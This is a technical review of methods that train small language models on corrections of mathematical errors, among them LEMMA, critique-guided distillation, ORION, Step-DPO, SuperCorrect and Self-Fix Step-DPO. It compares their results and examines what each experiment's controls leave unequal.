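*LEMMA*, by Pan, Li and colleagues, trains students on recovery texts. It starts from a survey of model errors. On MATH, GPT-4o attributed 48.6% of LLaMA3-8B's errors to a misread question, 25.3% to the wrong formula and 15.3% to calculation. The usual way to collect more varied errors is to sample with more randomness, but this produced nonsense, such as a solution to a problem about selling duck eggs that includes "Quack!" and ends up pricing glazed muffins.

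Pan and colleagues therefore sampled LLaMA3-8B with moderate randomness and had GPT-4o write additional flawed solutions. They prompted GPT-4o to act as a careless student and make one type of error from the survey. GPT-4o also marked the first error in each flawed solution, and everything after that step was cut.

The teacher then repaired each error in two ways. In "fix and continue", it corrected the wrong step and carried on. In "fresh and restart", it criticised the attempt and solved the problem again, preferably by another route. Restarting makes sense when the student's approach is valid but laborious. For example, one problem gives $x + y = \sqrt{3}$ and $x^2 + y^2 = 5$ and asks for $x^3 + y^3$. If a student solves for $x$ and slips in the quadratic formula, fixing the slip still leaves awkward roots to cube. A fresh start can use $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$ to get $xy = -1$, and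 then $x^3 + y^3 = \sqrt{3}\,(5 + 1) = 6\sqrt{3}$. The teacher in Zhu and colleagues' work also starts from scratch when the student has no correct prefix to keep.

GPT-4o finally smoothed the transition between error and repair, and an answer filter left 88,900 texts. The main control was 88,620 fresh solutions by GPT-4o to the same training problems. The two sets average 623 and 620 tokens per text. The table gives accuracy with fresh solutions, then with recovery texts.

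| Student | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Average of seven sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 72.1 → 79.2 | 31.8 → 38.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 77.8 → 80.4 | 45.5 → 50.6 | 65.2 → 70.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.0 → 80.8 | 30.9 → 34.5 | 54.7 → 60.2 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 83.8 → 87.4 | 53.6 → 62.9 | 73.7 → 77.2 |

These gains are larger than those An and colleagues reported. The amount of text can't explain them, but its quality might. Pan and colleagues describe an answer filter for the recovery texts but none for the fresh solutions, so the control may have included wrong answers. The control also had about six solutions to each problem from the same model. These probably resembled one another, whereas different errors lead to different recovery texts.

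The LLaMA3-8B ablations make the source of the gain less clear. When Pan and colleagues left out the inserted errors or the restarts, they generated other texts to bring the total back to about 90,000.

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.2% | 38.3% | 62.4% |
| Only the student's own errors | 74.3% | 32.1% | 58.6% |
| Only "fix and continue" | 75.7% | 34.1% | 59.9% |
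| Flawed solutions not cut at the first error | 69.4% | 22.8% | 54.0% |
| Fresh solutions by GPT-4o | 72.1% | 31.8% | 58.3% |

When the corrections cover only the student's own errors, the average is just 0.3 points above that for fresh solutions, so almost the whole advantage depends on errors that GPT-4o made up. Pan and colleagues attribute this to variety, since a student tends to repeat a few errors. But the ablation also removes the correct steps that GPT-4o wrote before each made-up error, with the known solution in view. The student, LLaMA3-8B, instead trains on its own weaker prose up to the error.

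The result also seems to contradict the finding by Wu, Kapur and colleagues that students recognised inserted errors but seldom real ones. Both findings could hold if inserted errors help students solve problems without teaching them to notice their own mistakes. When asked to correct an earlier wrong answer, LLaMA3-8B scored 84.7% after training on recovery texts and 80.0% after training on fresh solutions. It scored almost as well, 83.8%, after training on error-free texts that gave a solution, an alternative method and a similar problem.

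Cutting the flawed solution at the first error mattered most. Without the cut, the training examples contain a series of wrong steps before any correction, and the student may learn to produce them.

The trained student sometimes corrects its own mistakes. In one problem, Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. The student set up the wrong equation and got 116.8 for Allen's present age. It then wrote that ages should be whole numbers, started again with $7k + 11k = 162$, and reached the right answer, 109. In another problem, about the cost of pastries, it calculated three amounts correctly, wrongly wrote that it had made a mistake in the previous step, and then added the same three amounts. A student whose training texts all contain an error may well learn to report one even when it hasn't made any.

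Pan and colleagues also repeated two earlier methods with LLaMA3-8B as the student and GPT-4o as the teacher. Training on corrections in An and colleagues' format gave 75.1% on GSM8K and 32.8% on MATH, which is 3.0 and 1.0 points higher than training on fresh solutions. Tong and colleagues' mistake tuning, which uses labelled errors without corrections, did worse than both, at 68.9% and 25.5%. Researchers still use correction fine-tuning as a baseline, for example in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026).

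### Reading the critique instead of writing it

A student that learns to write corrections may also write them when they aren't wanted. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that students trained only to write critiques sometimes ended an ordinary answer with "Conclusion: right". Their score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. An and colleagues' students may have been partly protected from this, because about 70% of their training examples for GSM8K were ordinary solutions.

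Critique-guided distillation puts the critique in the student's prompt during training. The student first answers a problem, then the teacher critiques the answer and writes a refined one. The student learns to produce the refined answer when given the problem, its own answer and the critique. At test time, it receives only the problem.

One training example asks for the mass of a nitride anion sample with $2.408 \times 10^{24}$ electrons. The student divided this count by 7, the number of electrons in a neutral nitrogen atom. The critique points out that the ion has 10, and the refined answer gives the correct mass, 5.6 grams. The student also made a factor-of-ten error in a later multiplication and answered 80 grams. The critique doesn't mention this second error, so it explains only part of the difference between the two answers.

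Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 problems collected from the web, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the teacher. The comparison with fresh solutions uses the same problems, teacher and number of training steps.

| Training | MATH-500 | Minerva-Math | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 33.5% | 85.3% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 41.3% |
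| Writing critiques | 51.8% | 32.7% | 84.8% | 15.7% | 22.5% | 41.5% |
| Fresh solutions by the teacher | 53.4% | 32.7% | 85.3% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 43.7% |
| Refined answers, with the critique in the prompt | 54.2% | 33.6% | 85.7% | 23.7% | 37.5% | 46.9% |

The paper emphasises the 5.4-point gain over writing critiques, but the 3.2-point gain over fresh solutions is a better measure of what corrections add. More than half of that 3.2-point gain comes from AMC 2023, a competition set with only 40 problems, where the ten-point gain amounts to four problems. The average gain on the other four sets is about 1.6 points.

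A second run, on problems derived from GSM8K and MATH, gave more encouraging results. The student averaged 47.0% after training on refined answers and 43.4% after training on fresh solutions. This time, training on refined answers gave much higher scores on MATH-500 (by 8.8 points) and GSM8K (by 7.5 points) and a slightly lower score on AMC 2023. Part of the GSM8K difference arose because training on fresh solutions lowered the student's score from 85.3% to 79.8%.

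Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also removed the critique from the prompt but kept the student's first answer. Accuracy fell, most noticeably on Minerva-Math, AMC 2023 and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The student was still learning to write refined answers, and removing the critique took away none of that target text, so this is a cleaner test of the explanation than the ablation by An and colleagues.

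### Letting the student rewrite the teacher's solution

In the methods described so far, the teacher writes the repair. *Enhancing Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation through Error-Aware Self-Reflection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORION, a method in which the student writes it instead. The teacher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, writes long solutions that are hard for small models to imitate. Given one of these solutions and its own wrong attempt, the student writes a short analysis of its error and then a condensed version of the teacher's reasoning. An answer filter kept between 60% and 71% of these rewrites, depending on the student.

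The student then trains on its own rewrites. The published training prompt contains the problem and the wrong attempt, although the paper's formula for the dataset includes only the problem as input. In tests the student gets only the problem, but it can still begin with an error analysis. When asked for the smallest difference between integers $m$ and $n$ with $3m + 4n = 100$, one student first criticised the handling of the equation in a solution it had not been given, then solved the problem correctly.

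Wu, Li and colleagues started from 10,000 problems and tested the students on AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The table gives the average over the four sets, with ten attempts at each problem.

| Training text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 43.6% | 24.8% |
| Teacher's solution | 54.9% | 46.5% | 26.1% |
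| Teacher's solution, with the student's error in training | 54.3% | 44.9% | 26.3% |
| Student's rewrite, made without an error | 56.1% | 48.5% | 27.3% |
| Student's rewrite, made with its own error | 57.5% | 49.7% | 28.1% |

Rewriting alone improved on the results with the teacher's solutions by 1.2 to 2.0 points. Showing the student its error during rewriting added another 0.9 to 1.4 points. Adding the error to training without rewriting helped only Llama, and only slightly. This fits Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' finding that a flawed answer is less useful without a critique.

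The contribution of the error may be even smaller, because the full method can produce several rewrites for one problem. Wu, Li and colleagues also trained two students on a sample of 10,000 rewrites, to match the number of teacher solutions. With a single attempt at each problem, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.3%, compared with 48.2% for the teacher's solutions and 50.1% for rewrites made without an error. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 30.0%, compared with 27.0% and 28.8%. Llama's lead over rewrites made without an error came entirely from the two small competition sets, which together have 70 problems, and it was slightly behind on MATH-500 and GSM-Hard. The paper doesn't give the number of rewrites made without an error, so the comparison with them is approximate.

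The students trained on text they had written themselves, and their solutions became shorter, so more text from a stronger model can't explain these gains. Qwen3-8B's solutions averaged 1,540 tokens after the full method and 2,576 after training on the teacher's solutions.

### What the comparisons hold equal

The four methods all have a control that limits the advantage of extra text, but each control leaves something else unequal:

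| Method | Gain over the control | What the control holds equal | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing corrections | 1.4 to 1.5 points on GSM8K | Teacher, target tokens | Flawed solutions as extra reading, more varied targets |
| Recovery texts | 3.5 to 5.5 points over seven sets | Teacher, number and length of texts | More varied texts, stricter filtering |
| Refined answers with a critique | 3.2 and 3.6 points over five sets | Teacher, problems, number of texts | A second draft by the teacher, longer answers |
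| Student's rewrites | 2.1 and 3.0 points over four sets | Teacher, source problems, number of texts | Shorter solutions in the student's own style |

The gains come from different tests, so their sizes can't be used to rank the methods. Together, they make it unlikely that the number of examples or tokens fully explains them. They are weaker evidence that the student benefits from learning what it did wrong. A teacher may write a better solution when revising an answer than when starting from scratch, and a student may find its own condensed version easier to learn, regardless of its earlier errors.

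To isolate the effect of the diagnosis, an experiment has to change the diagnosis and keep the target the same. Only Kapusuzoglu and colleagues come close to this, by removing the critique. They also report that the gains depend on how specific and relevant the critique is, which would be hard to explain if any text from a strong teacher worked equally well.

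## Preference training with teacher and student corrections

Every correction comes with the flawed text it replaces, so the two can form a pair for direct preference optimisation. Researchers disagree about who should write the preferred text and how much of the student's work to put in the prompt, both of which affect what the student is trained to do.

### Preferring the right next step

The simplest preference pair contrasts a complete correct solution with a complete flawed one. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found in *Step-DPO* that training on such pairs hardly helped in mathematics. A flawed solution usually contains correct steps before its first error, so rejecting the whole solution also makes those steps less likely. In the marbles example, a student that learns to reject the solution ending in 180 becomes less likely to write 2 × 80 = 160, unless the preferred solution contains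 the same step.

Step-DPO compares single steps instead. The prompt contains the problem and the correct steps so far, the preferred text is a correct next step, and the rejected text is the first incorrect step. One problem asks for the least positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The student correctly reduced this to finding a positive number equivalent to −2505 modulo 12. It then added 12 × 210 = 2520 but got 30 instead of 15. The preferred step divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9 and adds 12, which gives the right answer, 3. The two steps use different methods, so the student may also learn to prefer dividing over adding multiples of 12, even though both methods work.

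A stronger model does little of the writing. The student attempts each problem, and GPT-4 or a person finds the first error in each failed attempt. The student then continues several times from its own correct prefix. Lai and colleagues kept the continuations that reached the known answer and took the first step of one as the preferred text. This gave them about 10,000 pairs. In a smaller test with 5,000 pairs, single steps worked better on MATH than whole solutions:

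| Student | Before | Whole solutions | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

With the full set, six students already trained with SFT gained 1.0 to 3.0 points on MATH, and the largest students gained the most.

Lai and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the correct step, as a teacher would in a correction trace. Qwen2-7B then reached 55.1%, compared with 55.8% when it had written the steps itself. They argue that the student assigns GPT-4's wording such a low probability that it is hard to raise through training. The difference is 35 problems out of 5,000 for one student model, which is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that a stronger model's correction is automatically the better text to prefer.

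Later work has mostly kept the step as the unit of comparison. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the training signal from the first wrong step to every step, using a separate model to score each one.

### Preferring the teacher's correction to the student's

Yang and colleagues designed *SuperCorrect* because, in their view, Step-DPO shows the student a better step without explaining what was wrong with its own. Their preference pairs therefore rank the teacher's correction of a flawed solution above the student's own unaided correction. The teacher is given the reference solution when writing its correction, and a second model checks the result. The 20,000 flawed solutions came from three student models, and the final preference set has 10,000 pairs.

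One published example starts from the function $f(x) = 1/(2x-5)$ and asks for the largest $x$ at which $f(f(x))$ is undefined. In Step 4, the flawed solution simplifies

$$\frac{1}{x-2.5} - 5 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1-5x}{x-2.5}.$$

The numerator should be $1 - 5(x - 2.5) = 13.5 - 5x$, which is zero at $x = 2.7$. The flawed solution gets 1/5 instead, compares it with 5/2, where $f$ itself is undefined, and gives 5/2 as the answer.

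The teacher marked Step 4 as wrong, wrote the right numerator and reached 27/10. It attributed the error to a failure to distribute the negative sign, which loosely describes leaving out 5 × 2.5. The student marked Step 4 as correct and located the error in Step 7, where the solution picks the larger of the two values. It described 5/2 as irrelevant and changed the answer to 1/5, which added a new mistake and left the original one in place.

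This example also shows that the definition of the pair is incomplete. Yang and colleagues define the rejected text as the cause and correction the student gives at the first error. But at Step 4 the student gave neither and wrote only that the step was correct. The rejected text could be that approval or the misplaced correction of Step 7, and the student would learn something different from each.

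### The loss and one worked update

Let $x$ be the problem, $p$ the correct prefix, $t$ the teacher's cause and correction, and $u$ the student's. The loss for one pair is ordinary DPO with corrections in place of answers:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(t) - g(u)\,]\big).$$

Here $g$ is again the log-ratio, the change in a text's log-probability since preference training began, but now with both $x$ and $p$ in the prompt. As for any DPO pair, the loss starts at 0.693. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that some training has moved $g(t)$ to +5 and $g(u)$ to −2. The teacher's correction is now $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as before, and the student's has fallen to about 14% of its earlier probability. These changes sound drastic, but over a text of 100 tokens, +5 is a rise of only about 5% per token. The rest is arithmetic:

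- The margin is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7.
- The logistic function turns 0.7 into 0.668.
- The loss is −log 0.668 = 0.403.

The pair's next push on the student is about two-thirds as strong as its first, because the strength is proportional to one minus the logistic value, and that difference has dropped from 0.5 to 0.332.

The loss would also be 0.403 if $g(t)$ were −1 and $g(u)$ were −8, which would leave both corrections less probable than before. This outcome is realistic because, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), theoretical analyses show that DPO lowers the probability of rejected texts faster than it raises that of preferred ones.

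### The missing faulty step

Another oddity of the printed formula is that its prompt contains only the problem and the correct prefix, without the faulty step. In the function example, the prompt would end after Step 3, before the faulty simplification. Taken literally, the loss therefore trains the student to criticize a step that hasn't been written and then write the correct one. That could still improve the student's solutions, because the correction contains the right step, but the method would amount to Step-DPO with a teacher's comment added before the preferred step.

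The training may not have followed the formula closely. An appendix to *SuperCorrect* assigns the DPO stage a correction prompt that includes the whole solution to be checked. If the student received this prompt during training, its input contained the error and it was trained to find it. But the appendix could also mean only that the student used this prompt to generate its rejected corrections. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between these two interpretations.

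Self-Fix Step-DPO, the method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026), leaves no such doubt. It begins with ordinary Step-DPO. In a second stage, it moves the wrong step $e$ into the prompt and compares two ways of going on. The preferred text $c$ flags the error and gives the right step, while the rejected text $n$ is the next step of the flawed solution. The second-stage loss is

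$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x,p,e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x,p,e)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(n \mid x,p,e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(n \mid x,p,e)}\right]\right).$$

The leaking tank makes the differences easier to see. Steps 1 and 2 of that solution are right, and Step 3 wrongly adds the leak to the pump. The student's rejected correction in the second row is invented:

| Pair | Steps in the prompt | Preferred text | Rejected text |
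|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | 1 and 2 | The water rises by 12 − 3 = 9 litres a minute. | The water rises by 12 + 3 = 15 litres a minute. |
| SuperCorrect, as printed | 1 and 2 | Cause: the leak removes water. Correction: 12 − 3 = 9. | Cause: the unit is wrong. Correction: 15 litres an hour. |
| Self-Fix, second stage | 1, 2 and the wrong 3 | The previous step is incorrect. The water rises by 12 − 3 = 9 litres a minute. | Filling takes 180 / 15 = 12 minutes. |

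Step-DPO thus trains the student to avoid errors, while Self-Fix's second stage trains it to repair them. SuperCorrect's preference pairs train it to diagnose errors as the teacher does. Whether that helps the student avoid errors or repair them depends on what the prompt actually contained.

A weakness of Self-Fix is that every second-stage prompt ends in an error. The student never sees a pair in which continuing is the right choice, so nothing in this stage discourages it from interrupting a correct solution. The paper reports error recall, which measures how many of the wrong steps the student flags but not how many correct steps it flags by mistake.

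The order of the stages also matters. Qwen2-7B scored 53.9% on MATH after SFT on ordinary solutions. Adding only the first stage, which teaches the student to take correct steps, raised the score to 55.3%. Adding only the second, which teaches it to repair errors, lowered the score to 53.1%. Using both stages gave 55.6%, so for this student the second stage added little to the first and could not replace it.

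### What SuperCorrect's students gained

SuperCorrect also has two stages, and the headline gain combines them. In the first, the teacher rewrites 100,000 reference solutions as templates. These have tagged steps, extra notes wherever a step is difficult and a general summary of the method at the end. The student trains on them with SFT, and DPO on the paired corrections follows. The table gives accuracy after each stage, with ordinary SFT for comparison:

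| Student | Test | Before | Ordinary SFT | Templates | Templates, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 55.1% | 57.4% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 83.2% | 84.3% | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 51.9% | 53.7% | 55.4% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 46.8% | 49.2% | 50.9% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

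Qwen2.5-Math gained 15.1 points on MATH, 7.3 from the templates, which contain no corrections, and 7.8 from DPO. DPO added only 2.8 and 3.7 points for the other two students on MATH, and 2.3 to 2.5 points for all three on GSM8K, so Qwen's gain from DPO on MATH is the exception. The smaller gains are uncertain by about a point, because Yang and colleagues report two sets of scores for Llama and DeepSeek-Math after template training. The table has 55.4% and 50.9%, while a separate comparison of prompt styles has 54.1% and 51.6%.

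No control shows how much of the DPO gain comes from the corrections. The main comparison is with Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its failed attempts and tries again. Reflexion raised the template-trained Qwen student to 63.1% on MATH, but it involves no further training, whereas the DPO student trained on its pairs for eight passes. The comparison with Step-DPO uses only one problem, counting the numbers in a list that are factors of 34 or multiples of 7. The Step-DPO student missed 56 and counted five, while the SuperCorrect student found all six. A proper test would train the template-trained student on the same number of Step-DPO pairs and compare it with the SuperCorrect student on all of MATH.

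Yang and colleagues did test whether DPO improved the students' corrections. They took 500 flawed solutions from their own dataset and compared each student's correction with one by o1-mini, which served as the ground truth. OpenAI's o1-preview judged whether the student had found the faulty step and whether it had corrected it. The scores are shares of the 500 solutions, before and after DPO:

| Student | Found the faulty step | Corrected it |
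|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.43 → 0.67 | 0.12 → 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.08 → 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.23 → 0.42 | 0.07 → 0.23 |

All three students improved, more at repairing errors than at finding them. Assuming a student could correct only the steps it had found, Qwen2.5-Math repaired 28% of those steps before DPO and 69% afterwards.

These gains are hard to interpret because o1-mini, which supplied the ground truth, was also one of the teachers. A student that has learned to imitate its corrections should agree with it more often, even where it is wrong. The 500 solutions also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and Yang and colleagues don't state that they excluded these solutions from training. Testing the student against human labels on flawed solutions it had never seen would show whether it diagnoses errors better or only imitates o1-mini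 more closely.

### Which model the baseline measured

*SuperCorrect* presents its 70.2% on MATH as the best score of any model of about seven billion parameters. That claim depends on the baseline, which the paper labels Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and scores at 55.1%. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, a model with the same name scores 83.6% before any further training, 13.4 points above SuperCorrect's final score.

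Figures from the developers, Alibaba's Qwen team, support the higher number. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives MATH scores of 55.4% for the 7B base model, which has only been pretrained, and 83.6% for the Instruct version, which has also had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team tested the Instruct model without worked examples in the prompt, and the reported results include some from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. The 2026 paper also used greedy decoding.

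SuperCorrect's 55.1% is therefore almost exactly the base model's score. The simplest explanation is that the student was the base model under the wrong name, and Yang and colleagues do drop "Instruct" from the name in several places. But a mix-up between the two versions can't explain SuperCorrect's GSM8K baseline of 83.2%, which is below both the base model's 91.6% in Qwen's report and the Instruct model's 95.2% in the 2026 paper.

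The evaluation may have lowered the baseline instead. Yang and colleagues used a public testing program, the lm-evaluation-harness, and their appendix lists the tagged-step prompt as the one for evaluation. A model that had never trained on those tags could lose marks for its format. Two other papers show how large such effects can be:

- Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, required answers in particular tags. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.0% on MATH-500 and 48.6% on GSM8K, which they attribute to its failure to use the tags. After training on 700 arithmetic problems with correctly tagged solutions, it scored 71.6% and 90.1%. The GSM8K score is still slightly below what Qwen measured for the untrained base model.
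- Lai and colleagues list Qwen2-72B-Instruct at 59.7% on MATH from its developers' report and at 69.4% with their own prompt.

However, the Instruct model scored 78.8% on MATH-500 under the same tag requirement that sharply lowered the base model's score. Only an unusually unsuitable prompt would reduce the Instruct model's score to 55.1%. A mislabelled base model, tested in a way that also lowered its GSM8K score somewhat, fits the results better than either explanation alone, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

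The claim to the best score fails under either explanation, because Qwen's report was already out and Yang and colleagues cite it. If the student was the base model, the training improved it a great deal with relatively little data. It used 100,000 templates and 10,000 pairs, whereas Qwen used 2.5 million step-by-step solutions and reinforcement learning to reach 83.6%. If the student was the Instruct model, SuperCorrect either made it worse or measured it badly throughout.

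The 7.8 points from DPO are less exposed to this problem than the total, because Yang and colleagues used the same evaluation before and after DPO, and the student had already learned the tags from the templates. But the base model had unusual room to improve. Qwen's own training raised its score by 28 points without any teacher's corrections, so a large gain on this student isn't strong evidence for corrections in particular.

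The other two students give a better estimate of the gain to expect from this kind of training, because their baselines agree with those in other papers. Llama-3.1-8B starts at 51.9% on MATH in SuperCorrect and 50.4% in the 2026 paper. DeepSeek-Math starts at 46.8% in both SuperCorrect and *Step-DPO*. The two models gained 2.8 and 3.7 points. For an Instruct model that already scores 83.6%, the only available comparison is Self-Fix Step-DPO, whose best variant raised the score to 85.0%.

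### Style, length and access to the answer

Corrections from a teacher such as o1-mini differ from a student's in vocabulary and level of detail as well as accuracy, and DPO can lower the loss through any difference between them. If the student only becomes more likely to open a correction the way the teacher does, $g(t)$ rises even if the student is no better at finding errors.

Training could raise the log-ratio of the preferred text just by making the stock phrases in Self-Fix more likely. Suppose that the student initially has a 0.1% chance of writing "The previous step is incorrect" after a faulty step. If training raises this to 14.8% and changes nothing else, the preferred text gains a log-ratio of +5, the same as in the worked update, although the student is no more likely to get the right step after that sentence.

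Length matters because a log-ratio adds up over all the tokens in a text. A preferred correction of 200 tokens reaches +5 if each token gains 0.025 on average, while a correction of 50 tokens needs an average gain of 0.1. Long teacher texts can therefore produce a comfortable margin through very small changes to each token. Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its text. SuperCorrect's loss doesn't adjust for length.

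Their method can also mark a text as preferred because of its format alone. The student answers an arithmetic problem, and the teacher lists the errors and rewrites the answer. The student's answer passes only if it has the right number and the required tags. A right answer without the tags therefore becomes the rejected text, and the teacher's tagged version becomes the preferred one. Training on such a pair is reasonable if the tags matter, but it doesn't teach the student any mathematics.

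The teacher's access to the answer is harder to adjust for. Because SuperCorrect gives its teacher the reference solution, some preferred corrections may contain a step that nobody could justify from the problem alone, like the Hall of Fame answer in the earlier example. If the student also had the reference solution when writing its rejected correction, the main remaining difference between the two models would be skill.

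There is no direct evidence on how much these factors contributed to SuperCorrect's gains. Lai and colleagues' result with GPT-4's steps suggests that an unfamiliar style can hinder learning, and SuperCorrect's first stage may have reduced this problem by training the student on 100,000 texts from similar teachers. If so, the templates prepared the student for DPO as well as producing gains directly.

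### How much the explanation adds

Self-Fix Step-DPO has two variants, which allow a fairly clean test of the effect of the teacher's explanation. Both use the same 8,416 second-stage pairs, built from Lai and colleagues' data, with the same errors, correct steps and rejected texts. The plain variant puts the correct step directly after a stock phrase, while the teacher-assisted variant inserts GPT-4o's explanation of the error between them. The paper calls the plain variant teacher-free, although it depends on first errors that GPT-4 or people had already located.

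The table gives average accuracy over four tests: MATH, GSM8K, 385 problems from the 2023 Chinese university entrance examination, and 272 undergraduate science problems.

| Student | Before | Step-DPO | Self-Fix, plain | Self-Fix, with explanations | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after SFT | 49.0% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 52.3% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, after SFT | 50.9% | 51.1% | 53.4% | 53.1% | −0.3 |
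| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 50.2% | 51.9% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 65.0% | 69.8% | 70.2% | 70.4% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9% | 63.9% | 64.5% | 65.2% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.0% | 51.9% | 52.0% | 52.3% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 68.9% | 68.8% | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.5 |

The explanations added 0.3 points on average and less than one point for each student. Step-DPO added 1.4 points over the untrained students, and the plain repair stage added another 1.0, so most of the gain came from pairs without explanations of the errors.

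*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* says that explanations give a consistent advantage and make error location more accurate. With explanations, average scores rose for five students, stayed the same for one and fell for one. But the paper tests statistical significance only against Step-DPO, so it doesn't establish that the explanations made a difference. The undergraduate set is also so small that one problem can move its score by 0.4 points, yet it counts as much in the average as the 5,000 problems of MATH. On MATH alone, the gain with explanations was 0.2 points.

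Even this small effect may not come from the diagnosis, because the explanations also give the student more of GPT-4o's text to learn from. On the other hand, some explanations may have been wrong or too vague to help, and today's teachers would probably write better ones. All seven students also trained on errors from the same pool, whether or not they tended to make those errors themselves, which may have made the explanations less useful.

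Listing the errors in an answer may help the teacher more than the student. Wang and colleagues compared training with and without a step in which the teacher lists the errors before rewriting the answer. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, learned from the rewritten answers, not the lists. Its MATH-500 score was 62.4% before training, 63.6% after training with the listing step, and 57.6% after training without it. So the lists mainly prevented training from lowering the score. They weren't enough by themselves, since the score fell to 57.8% when the teacher had only one attempt at each rewrite.

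## Correcting the student's current attempts during training

A fixed set of corrections goes out of date as the student learns from it. Suppose a student usually forgets the first jar in the marbles problem. After training on corrections of that error, it nearly always counts the jar, but it now sometimes divides 80 by 2 instead of 4. The remaining corrections still address the missing jar, so the student keeps training on an error it rarely makes, and none of its data covers the division error.

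Kumar and colleagues made this diagnosis in 2024 and proposed SCoRe, which trains the model without a teacher. The model attempts a problem, tries again, and receives rewards based on its final answers, so it always practises on errors it has just made.

In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly such data becomes outdated. They trained two models to critique solutions over three rounds, each time using solutions from the round before. Each round's model then critiqued solutions from all three rounds. The table gives critique accuracy in percent, by majority vote over eight samples.

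| Critic from | DeepSeek-Math-7B: round 1 solutions | Round 2 | Round 3 | Qwen2.5-7B: round 1 solutions | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 18.5 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Round 2 | 26.9 | 25.4 | 19.2 | 31.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Round 3 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 20.1 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 24.8 |

Both third-round critics did 7.7 points worse on their own solutions than on those of the previous round. Stale data can't explain the whole drop, because every critic did worst on third-round solutions. Errors that survive two rounds of training are probably harder to spot. Between the same two sets of solutions, the first-round critic lost 2.6 points for DeepSeek-Math and 5.2 for Qwen, so staleness might explain the remaining gaps of roughly 5 and 2.5 points.

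Bao and colleagues also ran SCoRe as a baseline. It averaged 63.0% with DeepSeek-Math and 73.9% with Qwen across four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 60.2% and 72.3% for SFT on a fixed set of critiques and corrections. Critic-CoT, which uses SFT but renews its data over three rounds, scored 63.4% and 74.8%. Renewing the data in rounds therefore worked about as well as SCoRe's continuous training.

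### Letting the student finish the solution

Student-centred distillation again uses a teacher, which replaces one wrong step and lets the student continue from there. The method is also called SCoRe, but it is different from Kumar and colleagues' method of that name. The teacher can do this up to five times per task, and a correction enters the training data only if the student goes on to reach the right answer.

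*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* gives a theoretical reason for this design. Let a solution have $H$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the student departs from the teacher's choice at any one step. A student trained only on the teacher's solutions has never practised continuing from its own mistakes, so in the worst case one departure spoils every later step. The chance of a departure before step $t$ is at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$, and adding this up over all steps gives a bound on the expected number of extra errors:

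$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(t-1)\,\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

If the student's error rate is also at most $\varepsilon$ in the situations it creates itself, the bound falls to $H\varepsilon$. For ten steps and an error rate of 2%, the first bound is 0.9 errors and the second is 0.2. The second bound assumes that training on the student's own attempts achieves this low error rate, so this gives a reason the method could help but doesn't show that it does.

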